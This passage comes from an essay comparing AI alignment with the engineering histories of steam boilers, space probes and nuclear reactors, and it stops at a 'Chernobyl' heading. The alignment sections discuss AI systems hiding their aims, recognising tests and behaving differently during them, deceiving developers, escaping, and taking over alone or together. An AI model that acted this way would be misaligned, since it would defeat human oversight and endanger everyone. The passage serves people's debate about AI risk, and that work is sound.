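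The best early figures concern steamboats on the western rivers of the United States. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated yearly explosions and deaths per person-mile, meaning one passenger or crew member carried one mile. Combining their yearly rates with their mileage figures gives these totals:

| Period | Deaths per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
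|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 18 | 38 | 196 |
| 1830–1839 | 93 | 21 | 244 |
| 1840–1852 | 114 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 72 | 2 | 28 |

Between the late 1820s and the 1850s, the steamboat death rate per mile fell to a seventh of its former level, but deaths per year quadrupled because traffic grew about thirtyfold. A newspaper reader could therefore reasonably have thought steamboats were becoming more dangerous, even as they became safer. The risk did not deter passengers, and by the 1850s it was of the same order as the risk of dying in a car for much of the twentieth century.

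The worst disaster came in April 1865, just after the American Civil War, when the steamboat Sultana took on released prisoners of war at Vicksburg, on the Mississippi. The boat had a legal capacity of 376 passengers and probably carried more than 2,000. Its captain, who owned a share in it, earned five dollars for each enlisted man and ten for each officer. Workers had just spent about thirty hours cutting a bulging section out of a boiler and riveting a thinner plate in its place. The boiler exploded three days after the boat left Vicksburg, probably killing more than 1,500 people. The official inquiry blamed the poor repair, low water in the boiler, and the rocking of the boat, which made the water slosh and left parts of the boiler to overheat.

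Factories, sawmills and farms had boilers too. In 1880, 170 of them exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after the society's founding in 1880, and that the country had some 100,000 in service by 1890. That is about one boiler in 500 each year, or somewhat more, since fewer were in use earlier in the decade. Any particular boiler would very probably get through the year safely, even though one exploded somewhere in the country about every other day.

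Carelessness seems to have mattered as much as missing science. According to a text in the online archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, there were 157 explosions in American cities and towns from 1886 to 1896 and 1,985 in the countryside, although the cities had far more steam power. The writer was arguing for inspection laws and may have chosen the comparison to support them. Still, engineers in town and country had access to the same science, so a gap that large must have other causes, such as better equipment or better-trained operators in the cities.

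On 20 March 1905 an old boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where it was in use while a newer one was under maintenance. It shot through the roof, the building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier, and investigators blamed a hidden defect. The company had also added a fourth floor to the factory, and City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) found no evidence that the engineers had considered whether a boiler designed for three floors could serve four.

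### What made boilers safer

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, but it had no measurable effect. Local judges appointed the inspectors, boat owners paid them five dollars per inspection, and the law did not specify what they should check. A second law in 1852 put the inspectors on the government's payroll and required licenses for engineers and a safety valve in a locked case. It also made inspectors test every boiler once a year with water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure.

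The water test was important because it let inspectors find some of the weak boilers without hurting anyone. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler full of cold water that fails under pressure splits and floods the floor, whereas one full of steam at the same pressure throws pieces of metal through walls.

Langlois and colleagues estimate that explosions per person-mile would have kept falling without the 1852 law, but from a much higher level. They project 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853 without the law, compared with an actual 2.2, and 3.7 for 1860, compared with 2.2. Their paper is a first draft, and boat owners were adopting better pumps and gauges at about the same time, so the law's effect may be somewhat smaller than they estimate. The fall before the law came without any effective regulation. Boatbuilders and mechanics gradually improved their methods, and one new pump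 kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was at the dock, where most explosions happened.

On land, insurers took the lead. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured boilers only after inspecting them and kept inspecting them afterwards. Massachusetts adopted the strictest boiler rules in the country after shoe factory explosions at Brockton and, in December 1906, at Lynn. The engineers' society, ASME, extended the idea with a boiler code published in 1915. ASME notes that the 114-page book covered matters such as maximum allowable working pressure, minimum distance between rows of rivets and safety valve capacity. Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law.

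Boiler explosions had almost disappeared in the United States by about 1970, even though power stations by then used steam at around 160 atmospheres, while nineteenth-century boilers had seldom gone above ten. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* gives 127 deaths from boiler and pressure vessel accidents in the ten years to 2001. That is just under 13 a year, about a twentieth of the number in 1880. Human error was by then the main cause.

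Very little of this improvement came from theory, but some came from experiments. From 1831 to 1836 a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, with federal money, tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry. The team disproved the popular belief that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and boatmen remained confused about the causes of explosions until the government published long extracts in 1849. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes how working engineers resisted the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury had introduced under the 1852 law, and treats the guard as a failure of scientific technology.

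For a long time, theoretical calculations based on the forces between atoms greatly overestimated the strength of metal. In 1921 the British engineer A. A. Griffith explained that metal is weaker because it breaks at its flaws, and he showed how to calculate how large a crack can be before it suddenly spreads. Engineers took decades to adopt his method. Thomson concludes that people in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were learning "from mistakes, not from improved understanding".

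| | Engine efficiency | Boiler strength |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 1698 | 1698; high pressure by 1804 |
| Basic theory | 1824 | 1921 |
| Theory in practical use | 1850s | About 1980 |

By 1966, recorded experience had made boiler drum failures rare, but it could not show that a particular drum was sound. That year, a large steel drum broke during a pressure test at Cockenzie, a power station under construction in Scotland. The manufacturer had built it to a good modern standard, inspectors had examined it with ultrasound and magnetic tests, and it had passed six earlier pressure tests. A crack 33 centimetres long and 9 deep, in a wall 14 centimetres thick, had been there since the drum was made. Nobody was seriously injured, because the drum was full of water. If it had passed the seventh test, it would have gone into service and probably exploded there. To tell whether a drum was sound,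 engineers needed to know how small a crack could be dangerous and whether their instruments would find it, and the builders of nuclear reactors insisted on an answer.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

Comparisons between steam and computing are older than the debate about superintelligence. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) used the history of steam to discuss the dangers of letting computers control hazardous machinery. In the alignment debate, the comparison comes from a graph by Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that shows how hard various people expect alignment to be. Its scale runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" (the American programme that landed people on the Moon) and "P vs NP" to "impossible". P vs NP is the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly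 check.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He writes that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, the problem is somewhere between trivial and the steam engine, and the field is "very much up to that challenge". Most of the essay, however, argues that this condition may not hold. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still quite possible and that researchers have seen little evidence against it.

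His reason is that today's AI systems present only the easy version of the problem. People can still read a record of what a system did and judge it. When a system has turned out to have bad aims, it has usually written them openly in its reasoning. He expects future systems to do things too complex for people to check, and to be better at hiding their aims. He also worries about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as a company's chief executive does, because such training rewards acquiring resources and power. He thinks developers have done little of this training so far. In early 2024 he put the chance that it would lead to catastrophe at 20 to 25%.

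Hubinger in effect ends the steam-engine level at the point where people can no longer see the failures. The history of boilers supports that choice, because engineers misunderstood the causes of explosions for a century but always knew when one had happened.

### Dickens's argument and the replies

In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (January 2026), Michael Dickens argues that a problem of that difficulty could still be fatal. His example is the first steam-powered vehicle, which Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769 after four years' work. Earlier steam machines were mostly stationary pumps, and Cugnot left out the brakes. He is said to have driven the vehicle into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine having to build such a vehicle in 1765, with only the pumps to learn from, and dying if anything is wrong with it.

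He describes two ways in which an easy alignment problem could end in disaster:

- **Methods that stop working.** A developer aligns an AI that is nearly powerful enough to be dangerous, and then scales it up. The same methods fail on the new system, for reasons that a little tinkering would fix, but the new system is clever enough to pass the tests that caught its predecessor. It escapes before anyone can tinker.
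- **Haste.** A developer knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work, because it takes time and a competitor is close behind.

He thinks getting AI systems to do the alignment research would not remove the danger. If alignment is easy, its difficulty is no longer unknown, but the plan still relies on untried methods and failure would still kill everyone.

Cugnot is too weak an example for Dickens's case. Brakes were new to steam engines, but stopping a heavy vehicle was a familiar problem to anyone who had taken a loaded cart downhill. Boilers support his case better. If a single explosion could have killed everyone, nobody would put the steam engine near the easy end of a scale of difficulty. It is there because people survived thousands of explosions and corrected their practice afterward. The Sultana also resembles his second scenario, since its captain did not need new science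 to know that the boat was overloaded, and he stood to make money by ignoring it.

A boiler also cannot detect a test and behave differently during it, as Dickens fears an AI might, so a water test gave accurate but incomplete information. Hubinger reports signs that AI systems are getting better at telling when they are being tested. If that continues, developers may lose the harmless failures in testing that boiler inspectors relied on.

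Commenters on Dickens's post disagreed about what Olah's scale measures, and its labels don't make this clear. One suggested that it measures total effort, so the horizontal axis could almost be hours worked. If so, Dickens's point stands, because a problem could take no more work than the steam engine did and still have to be solved correctly the first time. Others thought that "steam engine" already describes a world in which developers don't have to succeed on the first critical try, or in which present methods of training and testing keep working all the way to superintelligence. In either case, the disasters Dickens discusses belong further up the scale, and his title is misleading.

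Another commenter objected that AI systems come in a continuous series. If current approaches work, a superintelligence will resemble the system before it, only bigger, and developers will have trained many smaller ones first. New and catastrophic faults could appear at any step, but that does not mean they are likely at every step. Dickens needs something like this stronger claim to conclude that methods that work on the last safe system will probably fail on the next.

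This is the best of the replies, and steam gives it partial support. Boilers also changed gradually. The typical pressure for the main engines rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. Boilers still exploded, but because the change was gradual, each generation failed in much the same ways as the last, and rules drawn from old accidents still applied. First attempts at something new went worse. Savery gave up on his pump, Woolf's first engine failed and Cugnot's vehicle crashed. The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether a superintelligence would be a small step from earlier systems, like a boiler at slightly higher pressure, or the first of a new kind of machine.

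One commenter who works on alignment objected to the word "likely" in Dickens's title, because a risk can be unacceptably high, as most people in the field think this one is, and still be below 50%. Dickens, for example, estimates a 10% chance that misaligned AI will drive humanity extinct even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. Few people would accept that risk, but it still implies that alignment would probably succeed in that case.

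## Rockets and space probes: no repair after launch

Boilermakers could learn from each explosion and build another boiler. The builders of a space probe can also improve the next one, but they cannot reach a probe after launch, and some faults appear only in space. Spaceflight is therefore the comparison that most strongly supports inferring probable failure from the lack of a known solution, and Yudkowsky has used it for years.

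### Why nobody reaches orbit by guesswork

A rocket has to carry nearly all of its energy with it. The rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, gives the speed a rocket can gain as Δv = *v* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *v* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the mass at take-off and *m*₁ is the mass left when the propellant has gone. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. With an exhaust speed of 3.3 kilometres per second, *m*₀ must be about 17 times *m*₁, so propellant makes up 94% of the take-off mass, leaving 6% for the tanks, engines and cargo. Dropping empty stages on the way up helps, but engineers still have little weight to spare. They can't guard against weak parts by making everything thicker, as a boilermaker could with boiler plates, because the rocket would be too heavy to reach orbit.

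Nearly all the parts must also work. If a rocket has 1,000 essential parts with no backups, and each works 99.9% of the time independently of the others, the rocket works only 37% of the time. If each part works 99.99% of the time, the rocket works 90% of the time.

The rocket also needs a course. The Moon covers about one part in 200,000 of the whole sky as seen from Earth, so a probe that flew straight in a random direction would almost never hit it.

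We can predict that a rocket built without a design will fail, because rockets have thin margins, many essential parts and a small target. To make the same prediction about alignment, someone has to show that a superintelligence is like a rocket in these respects.

### A world without calculus

*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI, is set in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares MIRI's initials. She worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso, a sceptic, suggests keeping the Moon in view and steering, or aiming at where the Moon will be when the rocket arrives. Beth doubts that steering fins will work high up, and thinks a pilot could correct a nearly good course but not a bad one.

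Beth's colleagues study an imaginary cannonball that circles a perfectly round Earth with no air. Newton used the same cannonball to explain orbits. Alfonso finds their work absurd, since nobody plans to fire spaceships from cannons. Beth answers that anyone able to plan a soft landing on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. In the dialogue, the cannonball problem stands for MIRI's mathematical work on idealised AI agents, which critics thought had little to do with real AI systems.

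Beth also estimates that a plan that sounds plausible, and that nobody has convincingly refuted, has roughly a 0% chance of steering a rocket to the Moon. She says a plan that is clearly well understood and seems certain to work might deserve 85% in the best conditions. She wants a sketch definite enough that other people can find its mistakes, not a mathematical proof of success.

This is almost exactly the inference in question, and it is convincing because the reader already knows how the Moon moves. The dialogue shows how a field could lack the concepts it needs without noticing, but it gives no evidence that AI researchers are in that position. Beth's near-zero odds also depend on the size of the target. Columbus was badly wrong about the size of the Earth and still reached land because a continent was in his path.

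Real rocket engineers were never in Beth's position, since Newton had published his laws in 1687. But *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that Newton's mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient. People also needed astrodynamics, the study of how spacecraft move, which developed from the 1930s, and had to solve many other problems that were at least as hard. The history of spaceflight can therefore show how often people fail when they have the basic theory, but not how often they would fail without it.

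### Probes that nobody could reach

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shifts the comparison between spaceflight and AI alignment from aiming to repair. In a passage quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, they write of a "gap between before and after": once a probe is out of reach, a failure is often irreversible, however careful the theories and tests were. Space always differs a little from the test chamber. In his review of the book, Steven Adler writes that engineers can only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing until the craft enters the Martian atmosphere. His example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought its software had probably mistaken the jolt of its legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

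Yudkowsky develops the point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. The designers of Viking 1, a probe that landed on Mars in 1976, foresaw that they might need to correct faults after launch, so they let it accept new software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut the radio link they needed to correct this or any other fault. They never regained contact.

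His second example is Mars Observer, which cost $813 million. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, after 330 days of flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a vacuum chamber but could not reproduce eleven months without gravity.

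Viking 1 is a weaker example than Mars Observer. NASA had planned for the lander to work on the surface for about 90 days, and it had worked for six years when the faulty update arrived. Most engineers would call that a great success. The example does support Yudkowsky's narrower claim that a mechanism for correcting errors can itself fail.

Yudkowsky argues that Mars Observer nearly succeeded because NASA started from an idea that, according to well-understood science, ought to work if nothing surprising happened. NASA's care and testing went into making it work in practice. He argues that the same engineers would refuse to build a contagious virus that made people immortal, because no theory describes what a finished one would look like. He puts aligning a superintelligence in the same class as the virus, since researchers understand the inside of a language model less well than they understand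 ageing.

### Three flight records

The examples in the last few paragraphs are mostly failures, and Yudkowsky chose them to make a point. Three other records give a fairer test.

| | Outcome | Known beforehand | Rehearsed on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger, 1961–1965 | Six failures, then three successes | How to calculate a path to the Moon | Separate systems, but not a whole flight |
| Ariane 5, first flight in 1996 | Lost its first flight; 112 full successes in 117 flights by 2023 | The guidance software had worked on Ariane 4 | The software, but not on the new rocket's path |
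| Viking, 1976 | Both landers reached the surface safely | Roughly what Mars's air and ground were like | The parachute and engines, but not a whole landing |

**Ranger** was an American series of probes, most of them built to photograph the Moon before crashing into it. Rangers 1 and 2 were test craft meant for high orbits around the Earth, but the upper stages of their rockets failed and left them in low orbits. Ranger 3 left the Earth too fast and missed the Moon by about 37,000 kilometres. Ranger 4 stopped responding before it hit the Moon. Ranger 5 lost power and missed. Ranger 6 flew almost perfectly, but its cameras failed. In July 1964 Ranger 7 sent back more than 4,300 pictures.

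Faulty stages, electronics and power supplies caused these failures, not ignorance of the laws of motion. Radio signals gave the engineers some idea of what had gone wrong each time. After Ranger 5, NASA stopped the flights for more than a year while a review board examined the programme. Among other things, the board recommended that engineers stop baking the probes to kill microbes, because the heat might be damaging the electronics. Each probe could fly only once, but the programme had nine of them. If everything had depended on Ranger 1, the engineers would have failed despite knowing the theory.

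Ranger 7 also fired a small engine on the way to correct its path. That worked because people on Earth could track the probe and calculate the correction needed.

**Ariane 5**, a European rocket, broke up on 4 June 1996, about forty seconds after its main engine ignited. Its builders had reused the navigation software from the successful Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, converted a measure of sideways speed into a format that could not hold a number above 32,767. The value never grew that large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed the same way. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

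The official inquiry concluded that engineers could have found the fault on the ground by testing the real units in a simulation of the new rocket's flight path. The loss resembles Dickens's scenario, in which methods stop working when a system is scaled up. Unlike with Mars Observer, a realistic rehearsal was possible, but nobody held one.

**Viking** is the best case for optimists, because NASA landed both probes on its first attempt to land on Mars. But NASA had prepared for it with earlier missions and tests. Mariner 4 had flown past Mars in 1965 and shown that the air was far thinner than astronomers had long assumed, and Mariner 9 had mapped the planet from orbit. NASA had also landed Surveyor probes gently on the Moon. To test the parachute, engineers used balloons to lift test craft into the thin air high above New Mexico, then fired them to supersonic speed. The landers also travelled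 with orbiters, and when photographs from orbit showed that Viking 1's planned site was too rough, NASA postponed the landing and found another.

Viking's success still depended partly on luck. The photographs could not show individual boulders, and Viking 1 landed about eight metres from one big enough to wreck it. Four Soviet landers had got as far as Mars in 1971 and 1974, and none worked on the surface for more than a few minutes. How much NASA had measured and tested before the landing was a better guide to Viking's chances than these earlier attempts, which alone would have suggested poor odds.

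### What a first critical try is

Yudkowsky's "first critical try" is the first time people operate an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, where a misaligned system would kill everybody. He says in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but some problems may not appear in those systems. His example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If that problem is about average in how early it appears, he reasons, around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear later.

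Researchers could try to produce the later problems early and study them in the laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only if they foresee every problem that matters, produce each in the right form, and find solutions that still hold for the real system. As with the parts of a rocket, the chances multiply. With ten independent problems and a 95% chance of dealing with each in advance, the chance of dealing with all of them is about 60%. Nobody knows how many separate problems there are, or whether solving one would help with the others, so the calculation only shows how much the result depends on those unknowns.

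The phrase "first critical try" can make ordinary risks sound alarming. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that a sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could contain a deadly poison. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. Having only one try is frightening only when there is some reason to think failure is fairly likely.

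Carlsmith ties the idea to the first point at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and he separates several ways this could come about:

- **One AI could do it alone.** People might prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system.
- **Several AIs could do it together.** This is harder to prevent, because people may need some powerful AIs to hold others in check, and the checkers could join in. Blocking communication between them might help for a while.
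- **Many AIs could do it without any agreement.** Each might seize some power at about the same time, for instance during a war. Cutting off communication would not stop that, though people would have more chance to recover if the attempts came months apart.

The first critical try is therefore partly a choice, because it would not occur if people kept AI systems from reaching any of these positions. Carlsmith thinks it is plausible that no single AI could ever take over, and he considers this worth working for. He is less hopeful about groups of superintelligent AIs once people rely on them throughout the economy. He adds that people might not know when the first critical try was happening, and that others could follow it.

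Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing. Before Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, one crew had orbited the Moon, another had tested the lander in orbit around the Earth, and a third had flown it to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Neil Armstrong had practised the last stretch on Earth in a jet-powered trainer, and had once had to eject from it. Each rehearsal risked much less than the landing but was similar enough to learn from. Carlsmith thinks the central worry about AI is that people may be unable to rehearse in this way with a superintelligence. This is a separate claim from the claim that they have only one try, and it needs its own evidence.

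### Christiano's reply and the argument over the last step

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had made a similar objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his response to *AGI Ruin*. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about it from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Researchers can already work, and notice progress, on small-scale models of alignment failures, standards for understanding a system's internals that they cannot yet meet, and unanswered theoretical questions. He thinks an AI's habit of deceiving its developers is a problem that people can study in advance.

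Like the commenter who told Dickens that AI systems come in a continuous series, he doubts there will be a large jump at the end.

Christiano still concedes that there is a good chance powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that no current alignment plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and being forced to confront their failures. He expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until too late. A chatbot with the wrong aims might sell well, for example, whereas a burst boiler was useless to its owner. He thinks this lack of pressure makes the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for science.

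His accusation is not quite fair to *AGI Ruin*, which says plainly that weaker systems can teach people things. But Yudkowsky's pessimism does depend on those lessons carrying over badly to stronger systems, and in *Irretrievability* he argues that they will. A project can have a single try even when most of its steps are recoverable. In 1940, French soldiers had many chances to fight German soldiers, but France had one chance to defend itself, and its fortifications had never faced a real invasion. Gradual change does not help by itself. The German army crossed the border one battalion after another and still arrived too fast for France to rebuild its defences.

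His main point, which Karnofsky illustrated with King Lear, is that watching an AI while it is weak is a poor way to find out what it would do with power. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which commenters quote under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this with making a colleague the mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople can still beat him up, to find out how he would rule a country.

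Commenters in that discussion pointed out the argument's weakness, which is that a difference in conditions may not matter. One remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

An alignment researcher in the same thread thought the town-dictator story left out most of what would happen. He expected many generations of AI systems, each with more ability and responsibility than the last. The story could end in a surprise only if all of them hid their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expected failures that grow in size, and thought it more likely that people would have had "many shots and missed them all" than that they would have had only one. Others replied that systems clever enough to matter would not reveal themselves early, and that fixing every visible case of scheming would not test whether people could catch the last one.

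The flight records help a little here. Lessons carried over to Viking because NASA had measured the conditions on Mars, and because thin air over New Mexico affects a parachute much as thin air on Mars does. They failed to carry over to Ariane 5 because of one unchecked number. Neither the parachute nor the software could recognise a test, but an AI system might, so rehearsals may be less useful to AI developers than they were to NASA. If the bad habits of AI systems show up clumsily and early, as the researcher expects, developers would be closer to the position of the Ranger engineers, who saw six failures before they succeeded. They would still have to stop and correct what they saw, as NASA did after Ranger 5.

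### Assembled from a design, or found by training

Critics of the book also doubt that engineering comparisons fit neural networks at all, and *IABIED Book Review* summarises one of their arguments. Researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little or no loss of performance, whereas swapping a rocket's fuel tank for a stabilising fin would destroy it at once. They can also add or subtract patterns in the model's internal activity to strengthen or remove particular abilities. Networks often become more robust as they get bigger, while a bigger rocket has more places to fail.

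These findings undermine the idea that a neural network has very few working arrangements and that its builders must design one of them. Training finds working arrangements that nobody designed, reliably enough to support an industry. Christiano adds that developers can shape the result on purpose. He compares training to breeding animals and suggests that if people had bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, those humans would quite likely have turned out that way. He thinks the breeding would plausibly stop working eventually, but at a level far beyond current human abilities.

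The objection is weaker against the part of the analogy about aim, because a network that survives rough handling may still pursue whatever it was pursuing before. Most of the accidents in the flight records were breakdowns, but a superintelligence that simply broke down would be useless and probably harmless. Yudkowsky fears something closer to a rocket that works perfectly but is headed to the wrong place. Viking 1's antenna is a better model of that than Mars Observer's valve, since the lander may have kept working for some time after it could no longer receive instructions.

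Rocket engineers could also trace a software failure to its cause more easily, because people had written the software and knew what each part was for. Less than seven weeks after Ariane 5 broke up, investigators had published a report identifying the routine that failed, the number that overflowed and the reason nobody had protected against it. Developers can seldom trace a trained network's misbehaviour to its cause in this way.

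## Nuclear reactors: a narrow margin calculated in advance

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor had a theory that let them calculate what it would do before they switched it on, and alignment researchers have no such theory. When the physicists started the reactor in December 1942, under the stands of a sports field in Chicago, it behaved as they had calculated. Experts involved in two later disasters also thought they understood what they were handling.

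### The chain reaction and its half-percent margin

A uranium-235 nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. This process, fission, releases a great deal of energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Natural uranium is awkward fuel because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb fast neutrons without splitting. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of early reactors, explains that a uranium-235 nucleus is over 200 times as likely to be split by a slow neutron as a uranium-238 nucleus is to capture one, which is enough to make up for uranium-235's rarity. Builders therefore spread lumps of uranium through a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons without absorbing many.

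The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation of fissions divided by the number in the previous generation. Neutrons are lost when the uranium absorbs them without splitting, when the moderator or an impurity absorbs them, or when they escape. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. At exactly 1 it holds steady, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

Over 99% of the new neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear at once. With uranium-235, about 0.65% come from the decay of fission fragments and appear about 13 seconds later on average. In a graphite reactor, a prompt neutron lasts about a thousandth of a second before it causes another fission or is lost. The average time between generations is therefore 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds, which is 85 times as long as without the delayed neutrons.

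The delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable. If *k* is 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. If all the neutrons were prompt, it would double every 1.2 seconds and grow a thousandfold in twelve seconds. With the delayed neutrons, doubling takes about a minute and a half, so an operator has time to notice and push in a control rod, which absorbs neutrons.

The delayed neutrons help only while the reaction depends on them. Once *k* reaches about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain it alone, because *k* × 0.9935 is then 1. Beyond that point, called prompt criticality, the reaction grows too fast for anyone to stop by hand.

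| *k* | Doubling time if all neutrons were prompt | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 1.2 seconds | 1 to 2 minutes |
| 1.003 | 0.2 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| 1.0165 | 0.04 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

The effect of crossing the margin depends on the reactor. Reed notes that a reactor would melt long before it could explode like an atomic bomb. Operators of some research reactors deliberately cross the margin for a fraction of a second, which they can do because the fuel pushes *k* back below 1 as it heats up. In a reactor where heat raises *k*, crossing the margin can be catastrophic.

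### What Fermi's group measured before building

Before building a full-sized reactor, Enrico Fermi's group took measurements on smaller stacks of uranium and moderator, which physicists called "piles", to predict how a larger one would behave. By the end of 1946, physicists in six countries had built about 90 piles, about 60 of them in the United States. Most could never have sustained a chain reaction.

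Fermi's main tool was the exponential experiment. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008) describes it from his patents and reports. The group put a neutron source near the bottom of a column of graphite and uranium and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. They could calculate how fast the number would fall from leakage alone. If it fell more slowly, the uranium was producing more neutrons than the materials absorbed, and a large enough pile of the same materials would sustain a reaction.

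The 1941 results implied that even an infinitely large pile would not sustain a chain reaction, mainly because of impurities in the graphite. Fermi's group worked out how much each impurity reduced *k* and found purer materials. Reed reports that the *k* implied by tests for an infinitely large pile rose from 0.87 in early 1942 to 0.918 after the group improved the uranium and its containers, and to about 1.04 by November.

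German physicists had access to the same basic science, but in January 1941 Walther Bothe concluded from a faulty measurement that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme therefore turned to heavy water, which was hard to get, and never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. Its failure would have been misleading evidence that reactors were impossible, or even very difficult, because it resulted from one bad experiment.

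The group began building Chicago Pile-1 on 16 November 1942. Each day they briefly removed the control rods and counted neutrons. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count and plotted the result against the number of layers. As the pile approached the point where the reaction would sustain itself, the count rose and the curve fell towards zero. He used the curve to predict that the pile would reach that point at the 56th layer, and he added a 57th to be safe. Any one of the control rods could stop the reaction, but he installed several, along with two emergency rods and an automatic one.

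On 2 December Fermi ordered a rod pulled out another twelve inches and said that this time the reading would "climb and continue to climb". *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that *k* reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing roughly 16,000-fold. Fermi then shut it down at about half a watt. Another hour at that rate would have doubled the power thirty more times, to 500 megawatts on paper, but the pile had no cooling or shielding and heat would have wrecked it well before then.

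As Fermi had predicted, the pile reached the critical point at about the layer he had named, and the reaction kept growing when he said it would, slowly enough to stop by hand. People could also check the basis for his confidence, because the same equations described the small piles and the large one. Regulators later required such calculations before licensing a reactor.

### Mistakes in a good theory

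Fermi stayed at very low power, which avoided effects nobody had foreseen. One appeared in 1944 at Hanford, in Washington State, where the first large reactor for making plutonium started up, then lost power within hours until the reaction stopped. Fermi and John Wheeler worked out that fission was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly. DuPont's engineers had built about a third more fuel channels than the physicists' design required, and filling these solved the problem.

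The physicists' theory had a serious gap, but the gap made *k* smaller, so it only delayed them. A different gap had the opposite effect in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that the designers expected lithium-6 to contribute to the blast and lithium-7 to be inert. In fact lithium-7 produced tritium, a powerful fusion fuel, far faster than they expected. They had predicted 5 to 6 megatons and got about 15. More than a thousand people were seriously exposed to radioactive fallout, and the number of deaths is still in dispute.

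Nielsen contrasts this with a report from 1946, in which physicists worked out whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it could not. They had no good measurement of how readily nitrogen nuclei would react, so they assumed a rate near the physical maximum and found that the air would still lose heat too quickly to burn. The designers of Castle Bravo instead relied on their best guess that lithium-7 would do nothing, which gave their calculation less protection against error.

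Even a careful calculation of a risk can be wrong, and that possibility adds to the risk. Suppose physicists calculate a one in a million chance of disaster. If one such calculation in a hundred contains a serious mistake, and one serious mistake in ten leads to disaster, the real risk is about one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, but they show how a known solution can greatly reduce a risk and still leave far more of it than the calculation suggests.

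### Chernobyl

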